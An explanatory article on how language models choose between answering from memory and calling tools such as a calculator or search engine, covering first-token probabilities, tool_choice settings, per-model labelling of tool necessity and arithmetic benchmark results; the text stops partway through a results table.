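# When language models answer from memory and when they call a tool, and how the prompt changes the choice

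## How a language model answers or calls a tool

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers connect these models to tools such as a calculator, a search engine or a database. The model uses a tool by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names the tool and gives its inputs. Other software reads the call, runs the tool and returns the result. For each question, the model can therefore answer directly or write a call. An unnecessary call takes extra time and money. If the model answers directly when it needed a tool, the user may get a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

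Take the question "What is 867 × 671?", put to a model that has a calculator. One possible reply is a sentence: "867 × 671 = 581,757." The other contains no answer at all, only a request to the calculator:

```
{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expression": "867 * 671"}}
```

The sentence comes from parametric memory, which is whatever the model can produce from its trained weights alone. This includes the results of computation as well as stored facts. Few texts contain this product, so a model that answers directly has to do something like the multiplication inside its layers. *Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, which hosts many openly available models, gives the same example of a calculator, which lets a model do arithmetic without computing the answer internally.

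### What the model reads

A language model produces direct answers and tool calls by the same process. It estimates $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$, the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of badly documented tools, gives this description as background. A token is a word, a piece of a word, a few digits or a special marker. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next distribution, until it picks a marker that ends the reply. Usually, no separate component inspects the question first and decides whether to answer from memory or call a tool.

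All causal language models, including those trained for chat, continue a sequence of tokens, so a conversation has to become a single stream of text before the model can process it (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). Code called a chat template joins the developer's instructions (the system message), the user's question and any earlier replies, and adds markers to show where each one starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on training models after their initial bulk training on text, describes the same conversion for tool calls. Some models mark a call with special tokens, while others write it as ordinary structured text.

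The developer describes the calculator in the prompt with a schema, a short structured record that gives the tool's name, a sentence or more on what it does, and the inputs it accepts. The calculator accepts one input, a required string called "expression". As Hugging Face's *Tool Use, Unified* points out, the model isn't given the function's code. Hallinan and colleagues write a tool as $t = \{n, d, p, e\}$, for name, documentation, parameters and executable function. In their formulation, the model's output depends on the question and on $n$, $d$ and $p$, but not on $e$.

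Commercial services add their own text around the schemas. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, the company's interface builds a special system prompt whenever a developer supplies tools. The prompt opens with a sentence telling the model that it has tools for answering the user's question, followed by formatting instructions, the tool definitions and the developer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how the service inserts the definitions into the system message, in a syntax the models were trained on, and bills them as input. A model with a calculator therefore receives a different prompt from a model without one, even when the user types the same arithmetic question.

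### One call from start to finish

The software around the model, called the harness, shows the model the tools, runs the calls and returns the results. For the multiplication, the exchange between model and harness has five steps.

1. The harness sends the model a prompt that contains the calculator's schema and the question.
2. The model writes the call token by token: an opening marker or bracket, the name "calculator", the expression, a closing marker. Generation stops there.
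3. The harness reads the call, passes 867 * 671 to the calculator and receives 581757.
4. The harness appends this result to the text, usually with an identifier that ties it to the call.
5. The model continues from the longer text and writes an answer, or another call.

Hallinan and colleagues write the call as $c = \langle n, \text{args} \rangle$ and the result as $r = e(\text{args})$. The model then samples its continuation $s'$ from $P(s' \mid q, \mathcal{T}, c, r)$, where $q$ is the question and $\mathcal{T}$ is the list of tools. In step 5, the model makes the original choice again with the call and its result added to the context, and it may repeat this loop many times in a long task.

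The model does not run tools itself. OpenAI's *How to call functions with chat models* states that the company's API does not run a developer's functions either; the developer's own code must do so. Providers do run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and in those cases the provider runs part of the harness.

Tool-call formats differ in detail. In the raw text that Google's *Appel de fonction avec Gemma 4* prints for a question about the temperature in London, a special marker opens the call, followed by the function's name, the city, a closing marker, and another marker that opens the space for the tool's response. Whatever the format, the harness must be able to parse the call. *ASA* (2026), a paper on adjusting tool use without retraining the model, counts an output as a tool call if and only if a deterministic parser reads it as a valid one. Text that resembles a call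 but has a broken bracket does not run the tool, and the user may see the malformed text instead of an answer. Two testers with different parsers can therefore report different call rates for the same outputs.

Many services offer a strict mode, which restricts the model's output so that a call's inputs fit the schema. This prevents formatting errors such as a broken bracket, but it doesn't prevent the model from making a call it shouldn't.

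### The choice at the first token

Many models choose whether to call a tool almost as soon as the reply begins. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, examined Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In this setting, the first generated token is the marker that opens a tool call if and only if the model makes a call, so the choice can be studied as a single prediction. The marker's probability can vary greatly with the request. On 200 coding tasks with the same tool and surrounding instructions, the 8-billion-parameter model gave the marker an average probability of 0.85 when the request was worded neutrally and 0.004 when it asked for analysis, with a verb such as "discuss".

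Some models commit later than this. Anthropic's Claude often writes a message to the user before it calls a tool. In Anthropic's own example, Claude writes that it will check the weather and the time in San Francisco, then makes the weather call. A tester who looked only at the first token would record that reply as a direct answer, so testing such models requires reading the whole reply.

Where the first token does settle the matter, a simple ratio captures how close the choice was. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, define it as

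$$P(\text{call}) = \frac{p(\text{tool token})}{p(\text{tool token}) + p(\text{best non-tool token})}$$

The tool token is the token that starts a tool call in a given model, and the best non-tool token is the most probable other token.

Suppose that, after the question about 867 × 671, the model gives a probability of 0.30 to the tool token, 0.25 to "867", which would begin a direct answer, and a total of 0.45 to other openings such as "The", "To" and "Let". Then P(call) is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.25), or about 0.55. Under greedy decoding, where the software always takes the most probable token, the model calls the calculator on every run. If the software instead samples each token in proportion to its probability (a temperature of 1), the model calls the calculator in 30% of runs.

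The two figures differ because a call can start with only one token, while a direct answer can start with many. The ratio counts only the most likely of those answer tokens, so it is a poor guide to how often a sampled model will call the tool. It does predict greedy decoding, which picks the tool token only when the ratio is above 0.5. If the tool token has probability 0.20 and "867" has 0.25, P(call) falls to 0.44. Greedy decoding then never calls the tool, while sampling still calls it one time in five.

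Intermediate temperatures give intermediate call rates. Lowering the temperature to $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one, which makes the most likely token even more likely. If the remaining 0.45 in the first example is spread evenly over nine tokens, a temperature of 0.5 raises the call rate from 30% to about 51%. The same model with the same prompt can therefore call the tool in 30%, 51% or 100% of runs depending on the temperature, which many reports of tool use mention only in passing, if at all.

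The ratio can also be written in terms of logits, the raw scores a model computes for each token before converting them to probabilities. This form helps when a prompt changes, because it shows that P(call) depends only on the gap between two scores. P(call) equals $1/(1 + e^{-(z_{\text{tool}} - z_{\text{best}})})$, where $z$ is the logit. In the example the gap is $\ln(0.30/0.25)$, about 0.18, which is close enough to a tie that a slight rewording could reverse the choice. Greedy decoding hides how close the choice was, because a question with a P(call) of 0.51 and one with a P(call) of 0.99 each count as one call. Cheng and colleagues recorded their models' calls under greedy decoding, which makes the runs repeatable, but their call rates may not match those of a product that samples.

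The probabilities come from training, in which developers show a model many examples of tool use and may then reward it for good decisions about when to call a tool.

### Settings that forbid, allow or force a call

In the cases described so far, the model's own output determines whether it answers or calls a tool. A developer can also decide this in advance with a setting that both large providers call `tool_choice`.

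| Effect | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No calls | `none` | `none` |
| Model may answer or call (default when tools are present) | `auto` | `auto` |
| Must call, any tool | `any` | `required` |
| Must call one named tool | `tool` with its name | `function` with its name |
| May call only tools on a shorter list | no equivalent value | `allowed_tools` |

Google's Gemini has modes named AUTO, ANY and NONE, and in some configurations one named VALIDATED, according to Lambert's comparison of May 2026.

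Forcing a tool call means choosing the first token for the model. Anthropic does this with a prefill, in which the service writes the start of the reply and the model has to continue from inside a tool call. The model therefore writes no reasoning or explanation before the call, even if the user asks for an explanation. On open-weight models, a researcher can get the same effect by making the decoding software emit the tool token, or can block a call by masking that token. In the multiplication example, the 0.30 and the 0.25 would then have no effect on whether a call occurs, so a forced call doesn't show what the model would have done if left to choose.

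Several of the newest Claude models no longer accept forced calls, though Claude Haiku 5.5 still does. Claude Fable 5 accepted all four values, but Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* states that Fable 5.1 returns an error for `any` and `tool`. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 have the same restriction. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic advises developers to leave the setting at `auto`, name the tool in the instruction ("Call the record_summary tool with your result") and use strict mode for the inputs. Such an instruction makes a call more likely but does not guarantee one. Anyone comparing these models with and without a tool therefore needs to check that each run in the "with" group contains a call.

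OpenAI describes `none` as imitating a request with no functions in it. Masking the tool token on an open-weight model blocks the call but leaves the calculator's description in the prompt, where it can still affect the text the model writes. These are two different conditions, so a careful tester who runs a model without its tool reports which one they used.

### Models that reason before they reply

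Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they reply. The first generated token then begins the reasoning, so P(call) at that position is not a useful measure. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studies two open-weight reasoning models and takes the first token after the reasoning as the decision token. Some models can call a tool at more than one point. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* describes models trained to use tools within the chain of thought.

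Reasoning can also change whether a model still needs a tool. A model that works through 867 × 671 in writing may calculate 867 × 600 = 520,200, 867 × 70 = 60,690 and 867 × 1 = 867, then add the results to get 581,757. The answer is then already in the text when the model reaches the decision token, and a calculator could only confirm it. Without reasoning, the same model reaches the decision token before the answer is in the text.

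Evidence from Esakkiraja and colleagues suggests that whether a reasoning model calls a tool may often be determined before it starts reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a tool call would follow. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probe's AUROC, which is the chance that it ranks a random call above a random non-call, exceeded 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. Its predictions at that point matched its predictions at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

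So the visible choice moves to a later position, but much of it may be predictable from the start. It is less clear how far this applies to a question like 867 × 671. One of the two benchmarks compares requests that an available tool can clearly handle with requests that no available tool fits, and the other also includes many requests that the tools cannot serve or that lack necessary details. In such cases, much of the decision can be predicted from the prompt alone. For the multiplication, the calculator obviously fits, and the only doubt is whether the model needs it.

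### Three separate questions

That doubt is separate from whether the model calls the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) distinguishes the two by running every task three times: without the tool, with compulsory use of the tool, and with the model free to choose. Comparing the scores from the first two runs shows how much the tool helps on that task, and the free run can then be checked for whether the model called the tool where it helps. If a model correctly answers 581,757 both with and without the calculator, a call in the free run is unnecessary. If it fails without the calculator but still answers directly in the free run, it has missed a call it needed. A log of the free run alone cannot establish necessity (whether this model fails without the tool) or utility (how much the tool changes the quality of the answer), because both depend on results from the other runs.

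After a tool returns a result, the model's final answer may or may not depend on it. The harness passes the result to the model as a string, and in OpenAI's description the model "will interpret that string as needed." The model doesn't have to copy it. Suppose a faulty calculator returns 581,577 instead of 581,757. The model might repeat the wrong number, write the correct one from its own weights, or call the calculator again. When the calculator works, the model can write the same sentence whether it copies the result or ignores it, so a correct answer after a call is weak evidence that the model used the result.

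## Finding out which questions a model can answer unaided

To judge a model's tool calls, a tester must first label each question as needing a tool or not. Some benchmarks give each question one label for all models, while others label it separately for each model based on that model's own answers.

### One label for all models

MetaTool, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues released in 2023, gives each question one label. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (2025) reports that MetaTool has 1,040 queries that test whether a model recognises when to use a tool. The same paper introduces a similar benchmark, MeCa, in which people reviewed every query. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) prints a prompt for the MetaTool task. The model reads four possible reasons for needing a tool, then replies yes or no. The reasons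 are live or external data, specialised inputs or outputs, specialist tasks beyond a language model's capabilities, and personalisation for the user.

A person can usually tell that a question needs live data by reading it, since no model's weights contain today's weather. But whether a task is beyond a model's capabilities depends on the model. If a large model multiplies 867 × 671 correctly every time and a small one often gets it wrong, a single label for whether the question needs a tool will be wrong for one of them.

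*Position* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a paper that argues for a general rule on tool use, uses sets to describe which tasks models can complete unaided. Let $\mathcal{Q}^{\text{int}}(m)$ be the tasks that model $m$ completes reliably without external tools. For a given group of models, $\mathcal{Q}_{\min}$ is the set of tasks that all of them can complete this way, and $\mathcal{Q}_{\max}$ is the set that at least one can. A fixed label for whether a task needs a tool can be correct for every model if the task is in $\mathcal{Q}_{\min}$, where no model needs the tool, or outside $\mathcal{Q}_{\max}$, where every model does. If the task is in $\mathcal{Q}_{\max}$ but not in $\mathcal{Q}_{\min}$, any fixed label is wrong for at least one model. Labels can also go out of date, because adding a stronger model to the group may enlarge $\mathcal{Q}_{\max}$.

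Fixed categories are still in use. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) sorts tasks into those that strictly require tools, those for which parametric knowledge is enough, and those that mix the two. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also sets levels in advance, with easy, medium and hard tasks in its benchmark, When2Tool, but checks them by running every task without tools. Most models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the medium tasks, so a yes-or-no label requires a cutoff for how often a model may fail.

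### Ten runs without the tool

Cheng and colleagues set such a rule and apply it to each model separately:

1. Run the model on the question ten times without the tool, at a temperature of 0.7.
2. Check each answer against the correct one.
3. If all ten are right, mark the tool as unnecessary for this model. If even one is wrong, mark it as necessary.
4. Give the model the tool, run it under greedy decoding, and record whether it makes a call.

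They did this for four open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Qwen3 family and two from the Llama family. The models could use a calculator for 4,000 generated arithmetic problems and a search engine for the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. Calling the tool for a question marked as not needing it is overuse, and answering directly when the question is marked as needing it is underuse. The mismatch rate is the share of questions with either.

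The rule in step 3 is strict. If a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, independently on each run, it passes all $N$ runs with probability $p^N$. A model that is right 97% of the time passes all ten runs with probability $0.97^{10}$, or about 74%. In the other 26% of cases, the procedure marks the calculator as necessary for a question the model almost always gets right.

| Chance of a right answer on one run | Passes 5 runs | Passes 10 runs | Passes 15 runs |
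|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 63% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 4% |

The procedure also makes the opposite mistake, since a model that gets a question wrong one time in five still answers correctly in all ten runs 11% of the time. With ten runs, a question is equally likely to pass or fail when the model's probability of answering it correctly is $p \approx 0.93$. This value is 0.87 with five runs and 0.95 with fifteen.

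Cheng and colleagues repeated the labelling with five and fifteen runs. Averaged over the four models, the share of arithmetic problems marked as needing a calculator rose from 26.2% with five runs to 32.0% with ten and 34.7% with fifteen. On TruthfulQA the figures were 22.5%, 28.2% and 31.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the share rose by more than half on the same arithmetic problems, from 10.2% to 16.3%. Temperature mattered less. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the average share from 29.9% to 33.3% on arithmetic and hardly changed it on TruthfulQA.

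Cheng and colleagues conclude that their qualitative findings do not depend on the exact settings. That is plausible for the finding that models often call tools unnecessarily and fail to call them when needed. The sizes of these two errors are more likely to change with the settings. If a stricter test reclassifies a question as needing a tool, calling one no longer counts as overuse, and answering directly now counts as underuse. Two mismatch rates are therefore comparable only if the testers used the same number of runs and the same temperature.

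The procedure also takes the label from sampled answers but the action from greedy decoding. If one of a model's ten samples for a question was wrong, the procedure can record underuse even though the greedy answer the user got was correct.

Testers could avoid the ten runs by asking the model whether it needs a tool, as the MetaTool prompt does. Cheng and colleagues tried this, having each model answer yes or no before it tackled the question. On arithmetic, the correlation between these replies and the ten-run labels was between 0.07 and 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance. On TruthfulQA, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" to every question. Asking also made the models switch between calling a tool and answering directly on 18% to 49% of questions, compared with the ordinary prompt. A benchmark that asks for a yes or no may therefore measure behaviour that a product would not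 show.

### Whether the tool would help

A model that is unreliable alone may do no better with the tool. *To Call or Not to Call* puts numbers on this by scoring each question $x$ in its no-tool run, $s^{\text{NT}}(x)$, and its always-tool run, $s^{\text{AT}}(x)$. The model needs the tool when $s^{\text{NT}}(x)$ falls below a chosen standard of quality, and the utility of the tool is

$$\Delta^\star(x) = s^{\text{AT}}(x) - s^{\text{NT}}(x)$$

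A tool cannot raise a score that is already perfect without it, and it may not raise a poor one. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) similarly compares a model's answers with and without the tool to sort training questions, and puts those the model gets right only without the tool in a separate category.

The main example in *To Call or Not to Call* uses 500 names and terms taken from real ChatGPT conversations. For each one, the researchers asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to write a paragraph on what it knew. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then split the paragraph into separate claims and checked each against the web. The score is the share of claims that were correct. The researchers sorted scores into a low band (up to 0.1), a middle band (0.1 to 0.9) and a high band (0.9 and above), and counted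 the low and middle bands as needing search. Their grid of results reduces to two rows:

| Score without search | Questions | Moved to a higher band with search | Same band | Moved to a lower band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (search needed) | 350 | 154 (44%) | 188 (54%) | 8 (2%) |
| High (search not needed) | 150 | not possible | 102 (68%) | 48 (32%) |

Search raised fewer than half of the needy cases to a higher band and made nearly a third of the other cases worse. One that got worse was the entry "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1. The search results were about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and an American women's team called Sky Blue FC. The model wrote about the clubs instead, and its score fell to 0.58.

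The 32% probably overstates the harm. The high band holds questions that scored well in a single run, and some would have scored lower in a second run without search, since the checking itself relies on live web results. Likewise, some low scorers would have improved without search. Repeating the no-tool runs would show how large this effect is. The choice of score also matters. When the researchers graded answers for completeness instead, 11.4% of those with full marks got worse with search, and for relevance the figure was 8.5%. Three people reviewed the automatic grader's verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with at least 92% of them, but the labels were so lopsided that the paper treats this as limited evidence.

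### The best possible choices in hindsight

Once both scores are known, a researcher can work out the best policy in hindsight, which is to call the tool wherever $\Delta^\star(x) > 0$. On the 500 questions, this policy would have given GPT-OSS-120B an average score of 0.81, compared with 0.72 for the model's own choices. The paper describes this policy as an upper bound because it uses outcomes that are not available to any model before the call.

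Random variation can push this bound well above any achievable score. Suppose a model answers a set of questions correctly 80% of the time, and a useless tool leaves that figure at 80%. On each question, the hindsight policy picks whichever run was correct, with or without the tool, so it fails only when both runs fail. If the runs are independent, this happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and the policy scores 96%. No policy that decides in advance can score more than 80% on average, so the apparent 16-point shortfall is entirely due to chance.

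The size of this effect in the real data is unclear. The open-weight models ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the variation in their answers but not the variation in search results and grading. GPT-5.5, the one closed model tested, ran at temperature 1. For GPT-OSS-120B, the hindsight policy calls search on 61% of the questions, but only 31% moved to a higher band. The other calls produced gains within a band. Some of those gains could be large, since the middle band runs from 0.1 to 0.9, but others may be too small to distinguish from noise. Averaging several runs in each condition before comparing them would lower the bound and make it more realistic.

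The framework accounts for the cost of calls, which it terms affordability, by limiting their number. If the limit is $K$ calls, the ideal policy uses them on the $K$ questions with the largest positive gains. For the model's own policy, only the first $K$ calls count. Suppose search would raise the scores on three successive questions by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and the limit is one call. The ideal policy gains 0.6. A model that searches on all three gains 0.1, because only its call on the first question counts. Part of this gap is also unavoidable, because a model that meets questions one at a time can't rank them all in advance. However, the tested models often exceeded limits stated in their prompts too.

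### Never calling and always calling

Two fixed policies, never calling the tool and always calling it, give a more practical comparison than the hindsight optimum. Neither depends on the question, so a model whose choices do worse than the better policy gains nothing from choosing.

Under the method of Cheng and colleagues, the labels also give two baselines. A model that never calls a tool makes the wrong choice on every question marked as needing one, and a model that always calls makes the wrong choice on all the others. For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic with ten runs, never calling gives a mismatch rate of about 14% and always calling about 86%. The model's actual rate was 41.7%, nearly three times the rate for never calling.

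The mismatch rate counts an unneeded call and a missed one as equally bad, which favours never calling when few questions need the tool. But most unneeded calls to a free local calculator are harmless, while a missed call may produce a wrong invoice, so the scores matter too. On the 500 names and terms, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 0.61 without search and 0.76 when it always searched. When it chose for itself, it averaged 0.72 with only 30% as many calls as always searching. Searching on a random 30% of the questions would give about 0.61 + 0.30 × 0.15, or 0.655, so the model chose better than chance for the number of calls it made. Comparing it only with the two fixed policies would not show this.

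### Stale facts, lucky guesses and answers that need a source

All these labels depend on checking whether an answer is right, which is difficult when the right answer changes over time. *To Call or Not to Call* includes the question of who is the richest billionaire in China. A model may give the name that was correct when its training data ended, and repeat it on all ten runs. The procedure then marks search as unnecessary if the answer key dates from the same period, but as necessary if the key is current and names someone else. Extra runs don't help, because the model repeats the same outdated answer. The answer key therefore needs a date, and a person who flags questions whose answers change will catch cases that consistency alone misses. For these questions, a fixed label can be better than one based on the model's performance against an old key.

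A model can also pass a question by guessing. If it picks at random between two options, it is right half the time on a single run, but it gets ten independent runs all right only about once in a thousand attempts. Repeating the question therefore exposes random guessing, but it doesn't expose a model that always answers "no", which passes every run when "no" is correct. Testers can check for this by asking about related cases with different answers, or by changing the numbers in a calculation.

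The same problem arises when models take actions. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) gives the example of a model that looks up one charge and then refunds a different one. The details happen to match and the refund succeeds, but nothing the model looked up supports it. A score based only on the outcome would count this as a success.

A user may also need to know where an answer came from. A lawyer who asks for the date of a ruling may need to cite the document, even if the model remembers the date perfectly. A test that scores only correctness would count a search for that document as unnecessary. The definitions in *To Call or Not to Call* can cover this case if the score requires a supporting source, since an answer from memory then doesn't meet the standard. The tester also has to check that the source supports the answer, because a tool call alone doesn't ensure that it does. *Semantic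 Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) points out that some systems treat the output of a language model wrapped as a tool as if it were a database record, so a weakly supported claim gains authority just by passing through the tool.

### Should a model call only when it has to?

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent (a model that acts through tools) should use external tools only when "epistemically necessary", that is, when it cannot complete the task reliably by reasoning over what it already has, including its context. In their example of a decision rule, the model continues on its own if $p^{\text{int}}_t$, its estimated chance of success at step $t$ without external tools, is at least a threshold $\alpha$. Otherwise, it calls a tool. The estimate can change during the task, because a useful search result may enable the model to finish unaided.

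The rule excludes calls that add delay and expense for no benefit, and it would have prevented the search for "Sky Blue". But it doesn't account for how good the tool is. On one calculator task in *To Call or Not to Call*, squaring numbers of up to 40 digits, Llama-3.2-3B scored zero both with and without the calculator, so the calls didn't help even though they were necessary under the rule.

A standard calculation of expected cost brings the tool back in. Let $p_{\text{tool}}$ be the chance of a right answer with the tool, $c$ the cost of a call and $L$ the loss from a wrong answer. Calling is worthwhile when

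$$p^{\text{int}} < p_{\text{tool}} - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose a model is right 95% of the time alone and 99.9% with a calculator that costs one cent a call. If a wrong answer costs a dollar, the threshold is 98.9% and the model should call the calculator. If a wrong answer costs ten cents, the threshold is 89.9% and the model should answer directly. Wang and colleagues allow $\alpha$ to vary with risk tolerance and deployment constraints, so their rule could reproduce both decisions, but it would then be a cost-benefit rule, and "necessary" would mean little more than "worth the price". *Before Agents Decide* (2026) instead proposes that an agent judge, before answering, whether its evidence is ready for the decision, and gather or test more if it isn't. That would favour a search on the question about the billionaire, even when the model is confident without one.

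Wang and colleagues also favor restraint in tool use because relying on tools during training can stop a model's own reasoning from improving. If developers reward a model only for correct final answers and a tool reliably supplies them, the model can earn the reward without reasoning for itself, so its reasoning receives little training signal. This is plausible, but the paper reports no experiment to support it. Whether it matters also depends on what the developer wants, since a company that will always supply a calculator may not care whether its model can multiply three-digit numbers unaided. A deployed model with fixed weights learns nothing whether or not it calls a tool, so the argument gives no reason to withhold the calculator after deployment.

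## What models do with arithmetic when a calculator is offered

Arithmetic is a convenient test of these choices because every problem has one right answer and a calculator is free and exact. Models can also do much arithmetic without help, so they need the calculator for only some problems.

### How a model adds without a calculator

A person adding 36 and 59 on paper starts from the right and carries the 1. A model writes its answer from left to right, so if it answers straight away, it has to work out the carries before it writes anything. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this sum internally. They found that it runs two calculations in parallel. One roughly estimates the total, and the other works out only the final digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends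 in 5. The model combines the two to get 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Anthropic's summary of the work suggests this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. A model's account of its own method is therefore weak evidence of how it calculates.

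In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) gave several commercial and open models 100 addition problems at each length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

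Two kinds of error account for 88% of the mistakes by Claude Opus 4.1, 63% of those by GPT-5 and 92% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a misalignment, the model shifts one of the numbers sideways, as if it were adding 123,456 to 5,555,550 instead of 555,555. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from a column that adds up to 10. Close carry errors seem to occur independently of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it correctly answers a sum containing $n$ close carries with probability $(1-p)^n$, and this formula largely fits the data.

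It also helps explain why longer sums are harder. In random additions, about 19% of columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 20-digit sum has about 4 such columns and a 100-digit sum has about 19. If $p$ is 1%, this cause alone lowers accuracy from 96% at 20 digits to 83% at 100 digits.

### Problems that look hard and problems that are hard

The length of the numbers is visible before any calculation starts, so a model could learn to call the calculator when the numbers are long. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter and Jerzak, 2026) proposes a measure called arithmetic load, which is the total number of digits in both factors times the number of non-zero digits. For example, 867 × 671 has six digits, all non-zero, so its load is 36, while 800 × 600 has six digits but only two non-zero ones, so its load is 12. The measure explains more than half of the variation in the tested models' accuracy,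 which often approached zero once the load passed 100, roughly the level of two five-digit numbers. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so most of the errors came from the calculation.

However, the length of the numbers is an imperfect guide to a sum's difficulty. The sums 4,444 + 2,222 and 4,444 + 5,556 have the same number of digits, but the first has no carries and the second has four in a row. Accuracy also does not fall steadily with length. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its software splits long numbers into groups of three digits, and a leftover group of one or two makes the model more likely to misalign the digits.

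Long chains of small numbers are the clearest case of hidden difficulty. Cheng and colleagues included chains of 16 to 39 one-digit terms, such as one beginning 3 + 4 + 1 + 3 − 8, because they look simple but are easy to get wrong. A chain of 39 terms takes 38 steps. If a model gets one step in a thousand wrong, it gets the whole chain right 96% of the time, but ten times in a row only 68% of the time. Under the ten-run rule, the calculator would then count as necessary nearly one time in three. If a model's choice depended on the size of the numbers, it would call the calculator for 867 × 671 and answer the chain directly.

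### Four small models with a calculator

One-digit chains make up 11% of the 4,000 problems that Cheng and colleagues generated. The full set has thirteen families of problem in three groups:

| Group | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 21 + 59; 390 − 554; the remainder of 562 ÷ 8 |
| Short, with larger numbers | 31% | 4921 − 9108; 34 × 75; 867 × 671 |
| Several steps | 44% | 84 × 82 − 755 − 805 − 29; (67 + 68) × (52 − 88); one-digit chains |

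The four models disagreed with their own ten-run labels on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. The paper gives counts of needed and unneeded calls, and simple arithmetic on these counts gives the call rates and the results of the two fixed policies:

| Model | Called when needed | Called when not needed | Mismatch, own choices | Mismatch, never calling | Mismatch, always calling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
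| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 45% | 41.7% | 14.5% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 15% | 26.5% | 20.9% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 14% | 38.5% | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25% | 31% | 54.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |

Qwen3-8B calls the calculator much more often on problems where it needs it than on problems where it doesn't. Its mismatch rate is still high because it needs the calculator on only 578 of the 4,000 problems. It also calls on 45% of the other 3,422, and these 1,526 unneeded calls far outnumber the 140 needed calls it misses. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B instead miss most of the calls they need.

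Llama-3.2-3B calls the calculator less often when it needs it than when it doesn't. Calling at random at its overall rate of 28% would give a mismatch of about 51%, so its choices are slightly worse than chance. The reason is unclear. This could happen if the model called the calculator on short problems with large numbers and answered long chains directly, but the paper doesn't report call rates for each family of problem.

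These call counts come only from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues also studied the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, but for that model they reported findings about its internal activations, not how often its calls matched its need for the tool.

### When a missed call costs more than a wasted one

Never calling looks better for Qwen3-8B only because the mismatch rate weighs both errors equally. Suppose instead that a missed call costs $w$ times as much as a wasted one. The total costs for Qwen3-8B, in units of one wasted call, are then:

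- own choices: $140w + 1526$
- never calling: $578w$
- always calling: $3422$

The model's own choices do better than never calling when $w$ is above about 3.5, and better than always calling when $w$ is below about 13.5. If a missed call is a thousand times as bad as a wasted one, always calling is the best of the three policies. So the same counts that seem to show a model calling far too often can support a rule that makes it call more.

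Qwen3-4B's choices beat both always calling and never calling when $w$ is between 1.9 and 4.6, and Llama-3.1-8B's do when $w$ is between 0.8 and 1.7. Llama-3.2-3B has no such range. Its choices beat never calling only when $w$ is above 1.14, and beat always calling only when $w$ is below 0.84, so at least one fixed policy does better at every value of $w$. This must be true of any model that, like Llama-3.2-3B, calls the calculator less often when it needs it than when it doesn't.

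This calculation treats every missed call as a wrong answer, but the ten-run rule is so strict that some missed calls still end in correct answers. The calculation also assumes that a call fixes the answer, which depends on how well the model uses the calculator.

### Whether the calculator improves the answers

*To Call or Not to Call* measures this directly, by comparing its three runs for seven models. It has three sets of arithmetic problems:

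- GSM-Hard has 1,319 word problems with simple reasoning and large numbers. In one, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white.
- Chained multiplication has 1,000 products of several numbers of up to four digits, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13.
- Large-digit squaring has 1,000 numbers of 4 to 40 digits, each multiplied by itself.

Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had no calculator, when it had to use one, and when it could choose, followed by the share of problems on which it chose to use the calculator.

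| Model | GSM-Hard | Chained multiplication | Large-digit squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
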